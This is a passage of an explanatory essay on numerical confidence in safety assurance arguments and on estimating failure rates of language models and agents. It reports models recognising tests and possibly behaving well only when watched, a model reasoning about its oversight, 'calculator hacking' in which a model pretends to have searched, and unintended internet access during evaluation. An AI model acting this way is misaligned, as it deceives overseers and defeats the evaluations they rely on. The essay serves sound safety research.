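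Dempster's rule combines independent sources. Suppose one source assigns 0.7 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.2 to "either", and a second assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The rule multiplies every pair of assignments. The pairs that support "true" add up to 0.66, and the pairs that contradict each other add up to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. The rule discards the contradictory pairs and divides the rest by the remaining total of 0.81, so the belief in "true" is 0.66 / 0.81, or about 0.81. This result doesn't show that the sources conflicted, although in safety work a conflict between two tests is often the most important finding.

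Other researchers, including Denney, Pai and Habli, turn the argument into a Bayesian network. This can represent dependence that a tree of claims leaves out. For example, an error in a specification can cause errors in both the software and the program that checks its tests. But someone has to add those links, because the written argument usually doesn't contain them.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 such techniques for NASA. They reproduced the original examples where they could, changed the evidence and looked for implausible results. They found some for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce and one had an unsuitable example. Three of their cases are:

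| Technique | Change in the evidence | Confidence in safety before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Shafer | The proof for one of 21 hazards turns out to be invalid | 80% | 77% |
| Subjective logic | A software test fails, although a stronger proof succeeds | 94% | 90% |
| Bayesian network | Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 85% to 0.1% | 89% | 86% |

In the first case, the technique averages over the hazards, so good evidence about 20 of them hides the bad evidence about one. In the second, the claim is that all causes of excess radiation from an airport scanner have been eliminated, which depends on both the software and a backup timer. Confidence in the software falls to 49%, but the technique combines it with confidence in the timer as if either were enough. Multiplying the two confidence values would give about 40%.

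The network that Denney, Pai and Habli built for their experimental aircraft has the same weakness. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the aircraft's airspeed probe failed far more often than allowed, the most likely level of confidence fell only from "high" to "medium".

One of their objections, that confidence depends on how hazards are grouped, is weaker than it looks. They merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that confidence fell from 0.765 to 0.079. But the second figure comes from dividing the total for three hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555. Regrouping still lowers confidence a good deal, but the argument passes the technique's own loose test (uncertainty should not be very high relative to belief) both before and after the merge.

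The deeper problem is that the formulas measure different things. Suppose there are 20 equally important hazards, and engineers are 95% sure that they have dealt with each one. Averaging these figures gives 95%, which is the share of the risk they can expect to have dealt with. Multiplying them gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which is the chance that they have dealt with every hazard if the doubts are independent. Graydon and Holloway also criticise a technique that behaves like a product, because small doubts about many hazards leave almost no confidence in the whole system. But that low confidence is correct if a single neglected hazard makes the system unsafe.

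Defenders could answer that a method may work well in ordinary cases and fail in extreme ones. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility but want evidence for it, and they found little. The best experiment compared one technique with the judgements of 31 Master's students, but it used their answers both to set up the technique and to test it.

### Looking for doubts before calculating

Assurance 2.0 is Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing and checking assurance cases. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) leaves probability until last. Assessors first search for defeaters and either resolve them or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They then check that the argument is logically sound, so that each claim follows from the claims below it. The goal is a conclusion that no credible new information would change. Finally,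 they calculate confidence, mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would be worth its cost. In a 2024 presentation, Bloomfield gave the purpose as "to explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict".

The calculation depends on how the supporting claims relate to one another. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

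| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Average | 85% |
| All address the same doubts | Highest value | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

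The same evidence can therefore leave a doubt of 45% or 0.3%, depending on the formula used. Bloomfield and Rushby add a claim that justifies the chosen formula and give that claim its own confidence. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if assessors are only 90% sure that the two are different enough to justify this formula, the method multiplies 99.5% by 90%, which gives just under 90%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so it is cautious but a poor estimate of what the second analysis added.

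Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that their own method would reject the bad arguments before calculating anything, because nobody could accept an invalid proof or a hazard list with 0.1% confidence as sound. This answers the extreme cases well, but an average still hides milder ones. If engineers are 99% confident about 19 equally important hazards and 70% confident about another, the average is 97.6%. Reviewers would need to check the separate figures to notice the weak one, and Bloomfield and Rushby do recommend using the numbers to look for weak points.

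Assurance 2.0 also depends on people finding the defeaters. An assessor who has never thought of fog will accept an argument that ignores it. But the method at least requires people to search for missing possibilities, which Bayes' rule does not.

### Guards around learned components

Another response is to depend less on confidence in the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that very low failure rates require a thorough understanding of how a system works, as well as testing. They consider such understanding currently infeasible for machine learning, so they recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards that check their behaviour, and adding further layers of protection in case a guard fails. The Collins taxiing design, with its GPS and acceleration monitors, is an example.

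But a guard often has to perceive its surroundings too. To check whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, it has to detect the pedestrian, which usually takes another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and networks, limiting each to narrow conditions, and placing simpler guards around the ones that use AI. They contrast this with making the AI component itself trustworthy through training and testing, and accept that most systems will need some of both.

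When a network has a guard, the risk that matters is that the network makes a dangerous error and the guard misses it. If the network makes such an error once in 1,000 uses and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those errors, the combined risk is one in a million. But engineers have to measure the guard's miss rate on the network's actual errors, because fog could defeat both the network and its guard, or several barriers at once.

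### Whether doubt about the model can have a number

Most of these methods allow for the possibility that a calculated probability depends on a wrong model, but they handle that doubt differently. A Bayesian can include it in the calculation, as in the earlier example where an assessor's 5% doubt about a one-in-a-million target raised the overall risk to about one in 2,000. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula of this kind, although they prefer to resolve specific doubts first.

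Someone who favours imprecise probability would ask where the 5% came from. If the evidence supports any doubt from 1% to 10%, the risk in that example is between about one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Even that range is too narrow if nobody can say how bad things would be when the safety argument is wrong. When a doubt is specific, such as whether the test images included fog, checking is usually better than choosing a number. A number is more useful for the doubt that remains after checking, because leaving that doubt out amounts to setting it at zero.

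People also disagree about how numbers affect decisions. Graydon and Holloway warn that people can trust a precise figure more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example for each side. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, engineers worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look small. Officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and a number might have exposed the misunderstanding.

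Surveys have found that many safety practitioners are sceptical of numerical confidence, but not which format leads to better decisions. Graydon and Holloway propose testing whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. The first test needs only assessors and some arguments. The second is much harder because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

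## Can the approach be applied to language models and AI agents?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). In products, this choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Each prompt therefore has a failure probability, which engineers can estimate by sending the prompt many times, counting the failures, and applying the Beta-binomial update.

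Tracking a state is much harder. A taxiing aircraft's position and heading capture most of what matters, and the edge of the pavement is a fixed distance away from the centerline. Researchers haven't agreed on comparable variables for a general-purpose model that writes code in one conversation and discusses a medical symptom in the next. The operational profile is also open-ended, because users keep finding new tasks. Most work on language models therefore estimates failure probabilities instead.

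### Sending the same prompt many times

Safety tests often send each prompt only once or a few times. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time would have an 86% chance of passing three attempts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores on short tests can have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. The calculation treats the answers as independent, but Broadwater warns that shared server conditions could correlate them, which would make the stated uncertainty too small.

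Repeated sampling is expensive, especially for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. To reduce the cost, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, keep a Beta distribution for each prompt and send the next sample where it should most reduce uncertainty about the overall result. That result might be the number of prompts that the model refuses more than 90% of the time. If g is the posterior probability that a prompt belongs in that count, the prompt adds g(1 − g) to the variance of the count. With uniform priors, three prompts might look like this:

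| Refusals so far | Probability that the refusal rate is above 90% | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.03% | 0.0003 |
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 0.215 |
| 60 of 60 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

The next sample should go to the second prompt. The first prompt's refusal rate is the most uncertain, but it is almost certainly below 90%, so sampling that prompt again would not change the count.

In two small tests of agents, one on 15 simulated household tasks and one on 27 questions that require web searches, this method needed 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly. On 100 harmful prompts, the method had little advantage because the model treated nearly all of them the same way.

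Kher and colleagues treat the prompts as independent, which they describe as a practical starting point. This assumption can give odd results when failures are rare. If a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts ten times out of ten, uniform priors give a 95% probability that its average refusal rate is between about 90% and 93%. The estimate is this low, despite no failures in 1,000 attempts, because each prompt's prior adds one imaginary failure, for a total of 100. A single Beta distribution for all the prompts would give an average of 99.9%, but it would hide any prompt that behaves differently from the rest.

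### Combining different tasks

A hierarchical model is a compromise between these two extremes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model's use into domains, such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Good results in Python then raise confidence in the model's reliability in C++ but not in law.

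As in the earlier example with foggy images, the operational profile supplies the weights for combining the results. The same model can therefore have different failure probabilities for a programmer and a lawyer.

The method also uses imprecise probability, with a set of priors instead of a single one. In a simplified example with one kind of task, a model has failed 2 of 100 tasks. Each prior carries as much weight as ten tasks, and the priors' expected failure probabilities range from 1% to 20%. The posterior expected failure probability is then between 1.9% and 3.6%, and the chance of completing the next 20 tasks without a failure is between about 51% and 70%.

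These calculations assume that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents and long conversations break this assumption and need fundamentally different models.

### Rare harmful answers

At one harmful answer per million queries, a service that handles a million queries a day would produce an average of one a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such rare answers in five small open models. They sent each model 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around its safety training. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most likely next token, then 10,000 answers at random:

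| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and with this many answers even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer in 63% of batches of 10,000 safe answers. It must have wrongly flagged Olmo-3-7B's answers less often than that, since it flagged none of them for 82% of the requests, but such mistakes could account for part of the increase in the other models.

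Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They adjusted the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the adjusted model, and corrected for the change. With k answers, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and adjusted models, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the only harmful answer has probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the adjusted one. About 100 of 500 samples will then be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. If engineers took 500 samples from the original model instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all.

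In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to match its results. The method requires access to the model's internal values, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. It can also give too low an estimate if the adjusted model rarely produces some type of harmful answer that the original does produce.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

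To cover many prompts, engineers need a probability distribution over prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) constructs one artificially. Its method, RARETRAP, draws a random point from a Gaussian distribution and uses a second language model's numerical representation of tokens to turn the point into a prompt. It then estimates the probability of extreme behaviour in stages. For example, it might keep the 10% of prompts with the longest answers, generate similar prompts whose answers are at least as long, and again keep the top 10%. If 30% of the answers in the next batch exceed the final length limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

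RARETRAP needed as few as 200 answers to find extremely long ones and estimate their probability. Eshra and colleagues tested it on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Extremely long answers mainly waste computing power, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for dangerous behaviour. The estimates also varied substantially depending on which second model defined the prompts, and the procedure doesn't ensure that the tokens form a sensible sentence. The researchers stress that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

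### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

A company with millions of users already has a sample of realistic prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations with an existing model, with identifying information automatically removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. They had an unreleased model write the next reply, and an automated grader checked the replies for misbehaviour. The share of replies with each type of misbehaviour was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model was released, the same grader measured the actual rate.

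The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI has started using the method to complement its other checks, according to its announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates. The results across several releases were mixed:

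- When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. Where a comparison with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts was possible, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%.
- For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same was hard to beat. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 types, but not on average.
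- The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

The last error, a factor of 21, is far too large to be explained by sampling error. Two cases in 100,000 simulated conversations, with a uniform prior, would give a 95% credible interval of about 0.6 to 7.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for any type would have been a factor of about 2.5. A Beta distribution covers only sampling error, so here it would have assigned high probability to a range that excluded the real rate.

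The failure rates weren't constant either. The typical change in a rate during one model's time in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the system's instructions may explain some of that.

Outside researchers can try the same method with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, which is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones. But neither dataset provides much evidence about very rare events, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

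### Users who look for failures

All these estimates treat prompts as random draws from some source, but people who want a harmful answer will keep trying until they get one. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 attempts give them a 63% chance of getting at least one. If they find a wording that works 100 times as often, they need only about 100 attempts for the same chance.

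They may also share what they find, which changes the operational profile and may greatly raise the overall failure rate, even though the model is the same. Suppose a certain prompt produces a harmful answer half the time. If it makes up one in ten million queries, it adds 0.05 harmful answers per million queries. If it spreads online and makes up one in 10,000, it adds 50.

Developers use red teaming, a deliberate search for failures, to find such prompts before release. Eshra and colleagues point out that it can show where a model fails but doesn't give the probability of failure in ordinary use. One alternative is to count attackers instead of prompts. If 20 skilled testers each spend 40 hours on a model and none succeeds, a uniform prior gives 95% confidence that the next similar tester has less than about a 13% chance of success. This assumes the testers are independent and representative,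 but later attackers can learn from earlier ones. The estimate is still closer to what a developer needs to know than a failure rate per query.

### Tasks with many dependent steps

An agent working on a long coding task may use tools hundreds of times. It reads its own earlier notes and works with files it has already changed, so a small mistake can affect everything that follows.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per step of writing a false note about its task. The note does no harm by itself, but from then on the agent has a 1% chance per step of doing something harmful, such as deleting the wrong data. Over 100 steps, the chance of a harmful action is about 26%. If engineers tested each step in a new session with correct notes, they would never see a harmful action, however many tests they ran.

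This example is a small Markov chain with three states: correct notes, false notes and harm. It suggests that state models could be useful for agents with a narrow job. Engineers could track whether an agent has read untrusted text, has access to a password or has changed a file without a backup. The hard parts are finding a short list of variables that captures most of the danger and estimating the transition probabilities for each new model.

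Realistic test runs are also hard to set up, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm that engineers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They showed a third model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator could use the original run, the code and records of past tool responses. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. For GPT-5.4, misbehaviour rates in simulated runs were also similar to those in real ones.

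### Models that recognise a test

A language model might behave well only during tests, which a camera network cannot do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classed at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

A model's ability to recognise tests can make a clean test record almost worthless as evidence. Suppose engineers give a 5% probability to a model being "two-faced", meaning that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. The model then passes 1,000 tests. If it recognised none of them, a two-faced model would have had about a 0.004% chance of passing them all, so the posterior probability that it is two-faced falls to about two in a million. If it recognised 99% of them,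 only ten tests provided evidence, and the probability falls to about 4.5%.

A model can recognise a test when asked and still behave as it normally would, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves differently when it is being tested. However, in the tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, a monitor found many cases of the model reasoning about how it was being overseen. Such reasoning was rare in real conversations. It also seemed to influence the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployments.

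Simulated deployments are harder for a model to recognise as tests because the prompts come from real users. On all three of the study's measures of test awareness, the rate in simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. But developers still need artificial tests for dangerous situations that rarely arise in ordinary conversations, and models are most likely to recognise these tests.

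### Confidence in a claim about cyber misuse

Some safety claims depend on both test results and judgements about people and organisations. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it can't give attackers serious help.

Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that don't exist yet. The argument therefore includes a promise that if a new kind appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support the promise, and the researchers gave each an illustrative confidence:

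| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 90% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 80% |

Four further claims justify the steps of the argument. One is that a shutdown drill represents a real emergency. Multiplying all seven confidences gives about 20%. The more cautious method adds up the doubts, which total more than 100%, so it gives a confidence of zero. To reach 95% with either method, each of the seven claims would need a confidence of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the promise is only a small part of the full safety case.

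Part of the problem is how the argument divides the seven days. If detection takes two days, the first claim is false, but the developer can still meet the deadline by updating the safety case in three. Barrett and colleagues note that the claims depend on one another in this way. Engineers could instead treat the three durations as random variables and calculate the probability that their sum is at most seven days. They could update the distributions for the second and third steps with results from drills. The time to detection would remain difficult to estimate, since nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed.

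The researchers also set up a panel of 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini to get probabilities for such judgements in a repeatable way. Each copy had an expert role, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates, received a summary of the group's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, though it tended to give less extreme probabilities.

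The panel then considered eight doubts about the cyber argument, including that developers have reasons to avoid shutdowns and that serious attacks may remain secret. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. Over ten repeats, the standard deviations were 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows the method is repeatable, but the answers could still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts.

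Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved doubt is unsupported, so assessors shouldn't calculate a final confidence for this argument yet. The hardest doubt to resolve was whether monitoring would detect new kinds of attack. Assessors have to estimate the remaining risk before they can accept it, which is hard to do for attacks nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues found the process useful for improving a safety case, although credible numbers were hard to get. They suggest that developers could put a probability in the claim itself, such as a limit on the chance of cyber harm above a certain cost.

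### How developers state their risks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its overall risk ratings in words. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the risk of sabotage (autonomous actions by the model that contribute to a later catastrophe) as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

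The August report does contain the outline of a calculation. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it divides misalignment into types and breaks down the risk from each as

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

The report then argues in words that the relevant factors are low, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, multiplying a low probability by a low unprevented share gives anything from 0.01% to 1%.

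The factors also depend on one another. Much of the argument relies on the claim that the models probably couldn't misbehave without leaving signs that Anthropic would detect. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would always notice, because its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and the company found out only in a later review.

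Bayes' rule shows why the detection rate matters. Suppose the prior probability of a serious problem is 10% and monitoring finds nothing. The posterior is about 1.1% if monitoring would detect such a problem 90% of the time, but 5.3% if it would detect it only half the time.

Outside reviewers can examine such an argument even if it contains no numbers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the risk report did not adequately support another "very low" rating from February, for catastrophic risk from AI that automates research.

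A numerical rating would be no easier to justify, and no realistic record could confirm a very small probability of catastrophe. But developers could measure some of the factors behind that probability, for example by planting violations and reporting the share that their monitoring detects.
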